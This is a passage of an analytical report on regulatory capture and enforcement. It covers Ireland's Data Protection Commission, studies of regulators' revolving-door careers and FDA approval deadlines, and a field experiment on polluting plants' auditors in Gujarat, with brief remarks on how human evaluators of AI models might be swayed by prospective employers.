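The Data Protection Commission (DPC) grew from 196 staff at the start of 2023 to 295 at the start of 2026, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its funding for 2025 was €29.1 million, two and a half times the 2018 figure. During 2025, 66 people joined and 22 left. The DPC recruited lawyers and "regulatory technologists", helped 43 employees pay for academic courses, and exchanged staff with the Norwegian authority. Critics had mocked it in 2019 for offering a lead lawyer €60,000 to €70,000 to regulate some of the world's richest companies.

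The table gives the DPC's fines by the year in which it made the decision:

| Year | Total fines | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | None | None |
| 2020 | Under €1 million | Twitter, €450,000 |
| 2021 | About €225 million | WhatsApp, €225 million |
| 2022 | About €1.08 billion | Instagram, €405 million |
| 2023 | About €1.55 billion | Meta, €1.2 billion |
| 2024 | €652 million | LinkedIn, €310 million |
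| 2025 | €531 million | TikTok, €530 million |
| 2026, to November | At least €414 million | Google, €403 million |

The DPC's fines peaked in 2023, before most of the new staff arrived. One very large case can account for most of a year's total, so the lower fines since then do not show that the new staff achieved nothing.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) is slow to complete investigations. In September 2026 it fined Google €403 million for how the company had collected and kept data about users' locations (Data Protection Commission, 2026). European consumer groups had complained in 2018, and the DPC opened its inquiry in February 2020. The inquiry covered Google's conduct only up to that month, so the decision came more than six and a half years after the latest conduct it covered. At the end of 2025 the DPC had 87 inquiries open, and it had issued ten final decisions that year. At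 that rate it would need almost nine years to clear the open inquiries, though it also issued 92 provisional decisions in 2025.

The DPC has strong legal powers to demand information but still depends on what companies tell it. During its inquiry into TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China, TikTok said that staff in China could access the data only remotely and that it did not store the data there. In April 2025, TikTok told the DPC that some of the data had been stored on Chinese servers. In its final decision that month, the DPC fined TikTok €530 million for the remote access alone. It opened a second inquiry, into the storage, in July and inspected TikTok's offices in November.

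### How the other authorities can overrule Ireland

After investigating, a lead authority sends a draft decision to the other DPAs concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority refuses to change the draft to satisfy them, the dispute goes to the EDPB, which votes on the objections, normally by a two-thirds majority. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the EDPB's binding ruling.

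The WhatsApp case was the first Irish case to change dramatically in this way. In December 2018 the DPC began examining whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. Two years later it sent the other authorities a draft decision proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight of them objected, and the DPC could not reach agreement with them.

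The EDPB ruled in July 2021 that WhatsApp had broken more provisions than the DPC had found. It also told the DPC to recalculate the fine, counting each infringement and taking account of the whole Facebook group's turnover when setting the amount, not only when working out the legal maximum. The EDPB cut the time WhatsApp had to comply from six months to three. The final fine was €225 million, at least four and a half times what the DPC had proposed, but only about 0.3% of Facebook's turnover for 2020.

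The differences were as large in two later cases:

| Case | Irish draft | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, privacy information (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, personalised advertising (announced January 2023) | €28–36 million; users' contract with Facebook was a valid legal basis | €210 million; the contract was not a valid basis |
| Meta, transfers of Facebook data to the US (May 2023) | No fine; stop the transfers | €1.2 billion; stop the transfers |

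In the Meta case, the DPC had argued that an order to stop the transfers was enough and that adding a fine would be disproportionate.

By May 2023 the other authorities had overruled 75% of the DPC's decisions in EU-wide investigations, according to *5 years GDPR crisis*. There were only eight decisions, but the disputes led to tougher enforcement.

In the advertising cases, the EDPB also ordered the DPC to investigate how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp handled especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The DPC challenged this order in court, arguing that the EDPB could settle disputes over a draft decision but could not make a national authority investigate something new. The EU's General Court ruled against the DPC in January 2025.

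The EDPB issued no binding decisions of this kind in 2024 or 2025, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. The EDPB regards this as a sign that the authorities increasingly agree. It could also mean the DPC now proposes what it expects the others to accept. Either way, the power to overrule may have an effect even when nobody uses it.

### The case for capture, and the reply

People who think technology companies have captured the DPC usually point first to Ireland's economy. *Nur 400 Millionen Strafe für Googles jahrelangen Rechtsbruch* (Rudl, 2026) reports that almost half of Ireland's corporate tax revenue is thought to come from three companies, probably Apple, Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly. The DPC is the lead authority for two of them. Rudl adds that critics have accused the DPC for nearly a decade of dragging out cases, deciding in the companies' favour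 and even making secret arrangements with them.

The DPC's draft decisions are stronger evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss's test requires establishing what the public interest is, which is usually the hardest part. It is easier here because the EU's legislators wrote the law and a body of the DPC's peers ruled on what it required. In the largest cases, the DPC had proposed much less than that body required. It then sued, at public expense, to avoid having to investigate Meta's services.

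In October 2025 the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney as one of the three commissioners of the Data Protection Commission (DPC), who decide cases against companies including Meta. Sweeney had been a lobbyist for Meta for several years, leading public policy for Facebook in Ireland and later for WhatsApp in Europe. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) complained to the European Commission about the appointment.

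The DPC also has far more contact with the industry than with anyone else. It counted 1,222 "supervision engagements" in 2025, 498 of them with multinational technology companies. Bernstein and Kwak would both see this imbalance as a risk.

The DPC rejects this picture and told the Irish government in 2025 that the "narrative" about it was unfair. It can point to the €4.04 billion in fines it issued between 2018 and the end of 2025, which was 57% of the €7.1 billion total for Europe. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that this was almost four times the total for France, which came second.

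By September 2026 the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies had paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish court has to confirm a fine before the DPC can collect it, and companies usually appeal first. LinkedIn appealed against its €310 million fine in November 2024, and just over a year later the High Court was still hearing arguments about what sort of appeal the law allowed. The same court let TikTok continue its data transfers to China while it appeals against the order to stop them. Google challenged its fine in court within two months, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026).

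The DPC has fought these cases hard. When the High Court paused one of Meta's appeals to wait for a European case, the DPC went to the Court of Appeal and won. It also took the TikTok ruling to Ireland's Supreme Court. If the DPC had wanted to protect the companies, it could easily have let such delays run.

Appeals explain why companies haven't paid, but not why the Google inquiry took six and a half years, because an appeal starts only after a decision. A better defence of the DPC is that it is also slow when no technology company is involved. In October 2019 it opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. It finished its investigation reports in March 2021 and sent the health service a draft decision in December 2025. A shortage of staff or poor management explains delays like this much better than regulatory capture does.

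Neither of these explains the drafts. Overwork might explain why an office takes years to propose a fine, but not why it proposes €50 million instead of €225 million. The DPC may have read a new law differently from its peers. It may also have been more cautious because it has to defend each decision in the Irish courts, while the authorities that ask for a bigger fine do not. A third possibility, which the public record does not rule out, is that it sympathized with the companies.

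There is no evidence that the companies sought the low drafts and helped bring them about. Sweeney's appointment came after the disputed drafts, so it can't explain them. The government appointed her, so the appointment is evidence about political control at least as much as capture. So far the commission that includes Sweeney has fined Google €403 million. Its next decisions about Meta will be more informative.

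### Independence in EU law

The EU's Court of Justice uses a stricter standard for independence than Carpenter and Moss use for capture. It set out this standard in three cases under the law that preceded the GDPR.

In 2010 the European Court of Justice ruled against Germany, where state governments supervised the authorities that oversaw private companies. The court held that a data protection authority must be free from influence by the bodies it oversees and from any direct or indirect outside direction. The mere risk of political influence broke this rule, because officials might adjust their decisions in advance to please the governments supervising them, which the court called "prior compliance".

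The second case, in 2012, was against Austria. Nobody could give the Austrian authority instructions, but the official who managed it was a civil servant supervised by the federal chancellor, its office was part of the chancellor's department, and the chancellor had a right to information about all its work. The court ruled that freedom from instructions was not enough to make the authority independent. In 2014 it ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection commissioner's term early during a reorganisation, because the threat of early removal could also lead an authority to comply with the government's wishes in advance. The American position after Trump v. Slaughter is almost the opposite.

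Winning such a case doesn't require proof that any influence took place, so the test suits Laffont and Tirole's silent official, who leaves no evidence. The GDPR now contains similar requirements and also requires governments to give DPAs the staff, money and premises they need.

The rules leave some gaps. A few officials told FRA that a DPA is at risk if a ministry that runs large databases of personal data has to approve its budget. FRA suggested giving each DPA its own line in the state budget. The DPC has one, but another department still paused the DPC's recruitment. The GDPR forbids a commissioner to hold an incompatible job while in office, but it has no rule against appointing someone who used to work for a company the authority oversees.

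### Faster cases and more work

To reduce the delays, the EU adopted a regulation in November 2025 that changes the procedure for cross-border cases from April 2027. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. It will also have to tell the other authorities early what it sees as the main issues, so that they can object to the scope of an investigation before it is over. If the DPC had kept to such a timetable in the Google case, its draft would have been ready in 2022.

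The EDPB had asked for both this regulation and more resources in *Application of the GDPR successful, but sufficient resources are necessary* (2023). Setting a deadline does not give an authority more investigators. The DPC told the Irish government that the new procedure, together with EU laws on AI and political advertising, would greatly increase its workload.

AI has already increased that workload. The DPC oversees how technology companies based in Ireland use personal data to train generative AI models, and in April 2025 it opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts to develop its Grok models. This work is separate from the AI Office's enforcement of the AI Act. The Act also gives DPAs a role in overseeing certain uses of AI, such as those by the police. In October 2025 DPC staff attended an EDPB training camp on auditing AI systems.

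AI has affected ordinary complaints too. The DPC received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and said that many of the complaints involved AI. People can now produce a long legal letter in a minute with AI, and the DPC found that these letters were often inaccurate or invalid. Without meaning to, members of the public can now overload a DPA much as the companies Wagner described overloaded the EPA.

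### Reading the totals

The total an authority imposes in fines depends heavily on which companies are based in its country. Ireland's 57% share is less remarkable given that most of the largest technology companies have their European base in Dublin. A single fine on Meta makes up 30% of everything the DPC had imposed by the end of 2025. In the three cases in the table of drafts, other authorities overruled the DPC and raised the fines above its proposals by about €1.55 billion, which is nearly two-fifths of the total its defenders cite.

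In its annual report for 2021, the DPC asked for a better measure of success than the number of cases and the size of fines, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2021 Annual Report*. This was a reasonable request, since a company that changes its product after talking to a regulator pays no fine. By 2025, however, the DPC was citing its €4 billion in fines when it asked the government for money.

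Output is also hard to compare because authorities handle different cases. ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* reported that Spain's authority had sent out 41 draft decisions in cross-border cases by May 2021, with a smaller budget and fewer staff than Ireland's DPC. This is some evidence that money was not the DPC's only problem. But Spain was not the lead authority for Google or Facebook, and a case against a small company that doesn't want to go to court takes far less work.

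The surveys are most reliable on the narrowest questions, such as how many technical specialists an authority has and how many posts are empty. They show that many DPAs were short of skilled people, and some still are. They can't show how much better enforcement would have been with more skilled staff, because richer countries with larger authorities also have different courts, laws and companies to oversee.

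## Statistical studies of regulators' careers, resources and deadlines

Critics of Ireland's DPC point to a commissioner who used to lobby for Meta, but one career isn't enough to tell how past or future employers affect officials' decisions. Economists have therefore compared the careers of hundreds or thousands of officials with the decisions they made.

### Favours or skill

Of the two rival accounts of the revolving door, the favour account holds that officials go easy on firms that might hire them, as in Laffont and Tirole's model. The skill account holds that officials who want a good job in industry work harder. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, trace the skill account to two papers from 1995. Che argued that officials will invest in expertise, and enforce more aggressively, if industry hires them for what they know.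 Salant argued that tough enforcement also advertises an official's competence. Judge Rakoff, whom Miller and Curry (2026) quote, makes a similar point about American prosecutors. He thinks that convicting a senior executive can make a prosecutor's career, and that this outweighs any temptation to go easy.

Comparing how the same official treated different firms is a better test than comparing officials who leave with officials who stay. The second comparison is weak because the ablest officials may be both the toughest and the easiest to employ elsewhere. If the favour account is right, officials should treat their later employers better than similar firms, especially when those employers are hiring. If the skill account is right, officials who later leave should be tougher than their colleagues, especially if their new jobs use what they learned. An official could also be tough in general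 but soft on one firm, so a study of averages alone might miss the favours.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

The best data come from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Law firms file most patent applications for inventors, and they like to hire former examiners. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000. The office sorts applications by technology and allocates them more or less at random within a small group of examiners, so examiners can't choose easy applications from a firm they favour. The cover sheet on each letter names the law firm and the examiner. Supervisors have to review junior examiners' work but mostly just approve it.

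Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched just over a million patent decisions from 2001 to 2015 with lists of the people licensed to file patents. Examiners approved 63% of the applications. Those who later joined a firm had approved its applications 8.5 percentage points more often than they approved other firms' applications, after allowing for each firm's usual success rate. The uncertainty range for this estimate was about 3 to 14 points. Looser comparisons gave differences of up to 11.9 points.

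An examiner might approve more of a firm's applications simply because they admire them, and later apply to work there. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that never hired the examiner but had offices in the same ZIP code as the one that did. Examiners who later left also approved about 5 points more of these firms' applications, which makes sense if they hoped to work in that area and didn't yet know who would have a vacancy. Favour towards the eventual employer averaged 7.4 points in years of weak job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. Future leavers were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where they tended to end up working, but examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.

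The extra patents seem to have been of lower quality. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21–27% fewer citations in later patents, a common if rough measure of quality. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the examiners simply recognised good work. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't think a secret bargain is needed to explain the pattern, since examiners may just avoid annoying someone they are about to ask for a job.

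Across all firms, the patents granted by these same examiners received 6–9% more citations than their colleagues' patents did, so the examiners do not look incompetent or lazy. But their approval rate for all applicants was also about 4.5 percentage points higher, so the figures don't show that they were tough.

### Securities lawyers and bank supervisors

The deHaan study, published in a journal in 2015, found more support for the skill account. It covers 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, and 284 civil cases they brought over false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data collection, 196 of the lawyers were still at the SEC, 103 had joined private law firms, and 37 had left for other employers. Because 93% of the cases settled, deHaan and colleagues could not learn much from wins and losses, so they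 measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

In cases with damages, lawyers who later joined law firms obtained more than their colleagues did, but they did not differ on the other two measures. The difference was clearer among lawyers who went to firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation in this work had obtained 28% more in damages than those who joined a firm of middling specialisation. They were also about 7% more likely to have referred a case for prosecution or to have charged the chief executive. If talent alone explained this, lawyers who left for less specialised firms should also have been tougher, but deHaan and colleagues found no sign of that.

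Lawyers who left for specialist firms were less tough on some measures if they had worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if the new firm already employed many former SEC staff. These patterns hint at favours, because connections may count for more than skill in both situations.

The main weakness of this study is that its data begin when the SEC files a case. A lawyer who wanted to do someone a favour could drop the investigation before that, and no outsider would know. Michael Smallberg, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), made this objection in The New York Times. deHaan and colleagues tried to address it by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which are harder to drop quietly. They found no difference, which gives some reassurance about those cases but very little about obscure ones.

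In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. More supervisors moved to the private sector when their agency was issuing many severe penalties, such as cease-and-desist orders. Lucca and colleagues had reasoned that fewer would move at such times if banks rewarded leniency. They suggest that supervisors learn complicated rules which banks then pay them to explain. If this version of the skill account is right, the danger is instead that supervisors have a reason to favour needlessly complicated rules.

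The researchers call their own evidence "admittedly naïve", and it can't rule out favours to particular banks, because it compares total departures with total penalties. Strict enforcement may make banks more eager to hire people who understand it, including lenient regulators. The CVs are better evidence on retention. About 88% of those who became regulators in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Better-educated staff left sooner. An agency that loses people this quickly has trouble building expertise, whether or not they do banks favours before leaving.

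### When an employer gains from leniency

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because leniency does not always help the future employer. A patent law firm gains from every approval and can see which examiner granted it. But a law firm gains nothing when an SEC lawyer is lenient with another firm's client. It wants to hire someone who knows how the SEC builds a strong case, and a record of large damages is good evidence of that knowledge.

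Two other findings fit this explanation. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite two studies of credit rating analysts, who gave slightly higher ratings to companies they later joined. One of the studies also found that such analysts were more accurate overall. Lucca and colleagues cite a 1986 study of the FCC, the successor to the Federal Radio Commission. Commissioners who later worked in the industry voted in its favour more often in their last year, when the industry could easily see how each of them voted. Comparing visible and invisible decisions within a single agency would provide still more convincing evidence, but none of these studies does that.

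Nobody has collected comparable data on people who test AI models for governments, so applying these findings to them is inference. An evaluator of unreleased models has only a few possible employers among frontier companies. The company whose model is being tested may be one of them, probably knows who is on the testing team, and benefits if the results don't delay its release. These conditions are much closer to those at the patent office than at the SEC. Companies also compete fiercely for AI staff, and favours in the patent data were about twice as large when firms were hiring freely.

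But AI companies also pay people to find dangerous flaws, and may be glad to hear of one privately before release, so an evaluator who wants to impress them has good reason to search hard. The temptation to go easy on a company is more likely to come later, when the evaluator decides how serious the flaw is, whether it justifies a delay and what to publish. If so, an institute should worry less about ambitious staff running the tests than about the same staff grading the results.

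### Loyalty to a former employer

A separate question is whether officials who come from industry are more lenient. This is close to Kwak's prediction that a shared background makes officials lenient even when they have no job in prospect. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who came from private law firms and other SEC lawyers, though they had only 195 lawyer-case pairings.

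Kubic and Toynbee (2026), a newer and narrower study with a different result, examined accountants who review companies' financial statements for the SEC. According to Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, a reviewer who used to work for Deloitte is less likely to find an error when Deloitte is the company's accountant, and the same is true of reviewers from other large firms. The effect occurs even when the reviewer has no financial stake in the firm or continuing relationship with it. It fades over several years as the reviewer's old professional identity weakens.

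This is some of the best evidence for cultural capture. It also suggests why deHaan and colleagues might have found no effect. They tested whether former private lawyers were more lenient on average, and leniency toward one former firm would barely change that average.

### What cooling-off rules can do

A cooling-off rule temporarily limits what officials may do after they leave. American law bars former officials for life from representing others before the government on specific matters they handled personally. Senior officials also may not contact their old agency on any subject for a year, as PolicyRisk's *Executive Branch Post-Employment Restrictions* (2026) explains. They can still take private-sector jobs. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not represent clients before the SEC for a year but could advise them behind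 the scenes, according to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*.

Banning former officials from contacting their old agency makes them less useful as lobbyists but doesn't reduce the value of their expertise. This makes sense if the concern is that firms pay for access. It does much less about the problem in the patent data, where the law firm has already benefited by the time the examiner leaves. A rule would have to delay or forbid the job to reduce that kind of favour.

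Some American revolving-door restrictions apply only to officials whose salary is above a threshold. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao examined the records of 22 million federal employees and found an unusual number of salaries just below it (*Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, ProMarket, 2023). At the SEC, this bunching appeared only once the rule applied there. Some officials apparently give up pay to avoid limits on their future jobs, and the regulators among them pursue fewer enforcement actions.

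The estimated effects of changing the rules are small. According to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, removing all the restrictions would increase leniency by almost 3% and cut companies' compliance costs by about $340 million a year. It would increase the number of people willing to work for the government by only 0.07%, while the tighter rules that the three economists considered would reduce it by 0.14%. Cooling-off rules therefore seem to do some good, and the fear that they deter recruits seems exaggerated for the federal workforce as a whole.

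Tabakovic and Wollmann decline to recommend restrictions on the jobs patent examiners can take after leaving, because a ban could deter talented people from joining and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. In *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2025) found that after American states passed revolving-door laws, fewer new candidates ran for the state legislatures and sitting legislators were less likely to leave. These findings about politicians may not apply to engineers, but a rule with the same effects would be bad for an agency that needs fresh technical knowledge.

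The right length for a cooling-off period probably depends on the agency. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) notes that researchers' verdicts on the revolving door vary by agency. The usual one or two years would also be too short to outlast the loyalty that Kubic and Toynbee describe, and a rule for departing officials doesn't cover those who have just arrived. It makes more sense to keep new recruits off their old employers' cases for several years.

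Changing how agencies make decisions may work better than restricting where their staff can work later. The patent office could remove the law firm's name from the papers that examiners see, which would cost little and deter nobody from applying to be an examiner. AI testers will know which company they are assessing, because they need to deal with it to get access to the model, but a second person with no interest in working there could review their conclusions.

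### Lenient supervisors and thin budgets

Most American banks with a state charter have two supervisors, one state and one federal. A 1994 law made them take turns examining each bank, every 12 or 18 months, and the bank has no say in whose turn it is. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, saw that this rotation works almost like an experiment, because on average both supervisors examine the same banks in the same condition. Their sample covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*.

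Supervisors rate each bank's soundness on a five-point scale. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in the score for management quality, which depends most on judgement. After federal examinations, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital.

States with especially lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and more of their banks failed to repay federal bailout money from the financial crisis. Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence that leniency delayed needed action. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, because a bad local economy can produce both failing banks and reluctant supervisors. The researchers also report that banks with a larger gap between their two ratings were more likely to fail later, which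 supports their interpretation.

Agarwal and colleagues then asked why state supervisors were more lenient. Local unemployment had the largest effect, which suggests that state supervisors did not want to be strict with lenders during a local slump. State agencies with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. The study found no support for the revolving door as a cause. According to Lucca and colleagues, a later version found that harsher state supervisors left for the private sector more often.

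The rotation can establish that the gap is real, but the explanations for it rest on comparisons between states that differ in many other ways. Even so, this is rare evidence that understaffing can make an agency more lenient as well as slower. It makes overwork a somewhat more plausible explanation for Ireland's low draft fines. The finding about unemployment suggests another explanation, since Ireland's economy depends heavily on some of the companies its DPC oversees. Supervisors who worry about local jobs may be lenient even if no company lobbies them, so leniency need not be a sign of capture.

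### Approving drugs before a deadline

Governments often respond to a slow agency by setting deadlines. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide nine out of ten applications on time. The limit is six months for priority drugs, and for most others it was 12 months at first and 10 after 1997. The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff if it missed these targets, so it had a much stronger reason to meet them than the FAA had to meet its deadlines for the drone rule.

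The deadlines changed the timing of approvals. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For a priority drug still under review, the chance of approval in the sixth month was about eight times the chance in the fourth and almost twelve times the chance in the eighth. Before 1992, approvals in the sixth month had been unusually rare.

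The claim that the hurry made drugs less safe is much more contentious. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as serious if the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the FDA's strongest. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the FDA said its own approval dates were different. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said the agency could not reproduce the numbers and that it approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

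In July Carpenter admitted to missing four or five black-box warnings, and said "a whole bunch" were missing from the FDA's records as well. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) and 5% of 226 others (about 11), according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The difference is statistically significant, but the result is fragile because it would lose significance if three of the 13 drugs had the wrong approval date, and the two sides still disagree about dates.

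The 2012 article used more years of data. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that this dataset also contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Neither side was neutral, since Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had already disputed the 2008 article and Carpenter was defending his own finding.

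Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied informal deadlines and found that drug approvals surge at the end of the month, before holidays and above all in December, which accounts for about 20% of the total. Drugs approved in these surges led to more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). These findings don't settle the argument about the 1992 law, but they make it more believable that hurried reviewers miss things.

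Deadlines may still be worthwhile because patients get useful drugs sooner, which Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge could outweigh the harm. The FDA's drug centre more than doubled its staff between 1981 and 2005, so it did not have to work faster with the same number of people. A small office that gets a deadline without extra staff has fewer ways to meet it. The EU's new 15-month limit on draft data protection decisions could put small offices in this position, and a sudden rise in drafts in the fourteenth month would be a warning sign.

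### Too few decisions to count

Most of these findings come from large, long-established agencies in finance, patents and medicines, because those agencies make thousands of similar decisions and often record who made them. A small technical agency makes a few decisions, usually in teams, about products that are hard to compare.

An institute that tests a few dozen models a year makes too few decisions to run the same statistical tests on itself. Even a simple comparison would need about 500 decisions on its staff's future employers and 500 on other firms to have a good chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in the patent data. Reaching those numbers would take decades, and most of the staff would have left long before then. The institute could still record who judged each model and where they went next, which would at least let an outsider look into a suspicious case.

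## Field experiments on auditors, inspectors and public pay

### Why researchers randomise

The statistical studies had to base their comparisons on decisions that agencies had already made. In a field experiment, researchers agree on a change with an agency, then use a lottery to choose which firms get it.

The lottery matters because firms usually have reasons for the arrangements they choose. A factory that volunteers for a strict auditor is probably cleaner than its neighbours, so low pollution there would be weak evidence of the auditor's effect. Assignment by lottery does not depend on how clean a factory is or how well its managers know the regulator. With enough factories, the two groups will be similar on average, even in ways nobody has measured. If they later differ by more than chance would produce, the new arrangement is the likely cause. The history of the Federal Radio Commission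 offers no such comparison, because there was only one commission.

### Auditors chosen by the factories they check

Gujarat, in western India, has about 5% of the country's population and 19% of its registered manufacturing output. The state's pollution control board oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court concluded that inspections were failing and introduced private audits. Every year, each plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay an auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reported to the board.

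The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. The board certified auditors every two years and could remove any who filed false reports. No audit team could take more than 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants, auditors and officials agreed that the reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

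The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, 240 of them went on hiring their own auditors. The other 233 had a different system:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
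- In the second year, the fund paid for accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the plants that had chosen their own auditors. The first two rows below are for particles in smoke, which the law limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The last row covers all the pollutants.

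| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

When the colleges rechecked the plants, 59% of the readings were over the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports. This gap is evidence that the auditors' cluster of readings just below the limit was fraudulent. The cluster alone would not have proved fraud, because plants might clean their smoke just enough to stay legal, or a captured regulator might have set a limit they could easily meet. In either case, the rechecked readings would also have clustered just below the limit. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, probably because it was cheaper for auditors to invent a figure just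 under the limit than to take a measurement.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once. As Laffont and Tirole's model predicts, they reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had placed them, so the new system did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, from an average of around 190. The legal limit was 30, so a plant could improve substantially and still exceed it, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

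Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, apparently because an honest report was much more likely to bring them a severe penalty than it was for plants slightly over the limit. When the board's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the board's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's electricity. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, under 10% were that severe.

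The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence on false reports. It depends partly on a few plants with extremely high readings among those that chose their own auditors. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reasons to believe the extreme readings, since those plants had long records of violations. Air pollution showed no clear change. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they say this estimate is far from definitive.

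### Choosing, paying and rechecking

The experiment doesn't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. Testing the parts separately would have required many more plants.

Reported pollution at these plants had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began. Real pollution probably didn't jump then, so the payments seem to have made auditors more honest. But the lottery did not decide when the payments started, so something else may have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants outside the reform after a recheck there showed them that those plants could be rechecked too.

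Duflo and colleagues argue convincingly that the parts depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency will win more business, and occasional rechecks may not outweigh that incentive. If a central fund pays well but nobody rechecks the readings, an auditor can keep the money and invent the figures. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

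An agency that relies on private checkers should therefore be wary of adopting only the cheapest part of this design. Licensing auditors, as one American proposal would do for AI, is not enough by itself, since every auditor in the Gujarat study already had government certification. Rotating auditors was not enough there either. The experiment also gives a reason to worry about letting AI companies choose among competing private regulators, because Gujarat's auditors competed hard and many of them sold cheap reports that kept plants out of trouble.

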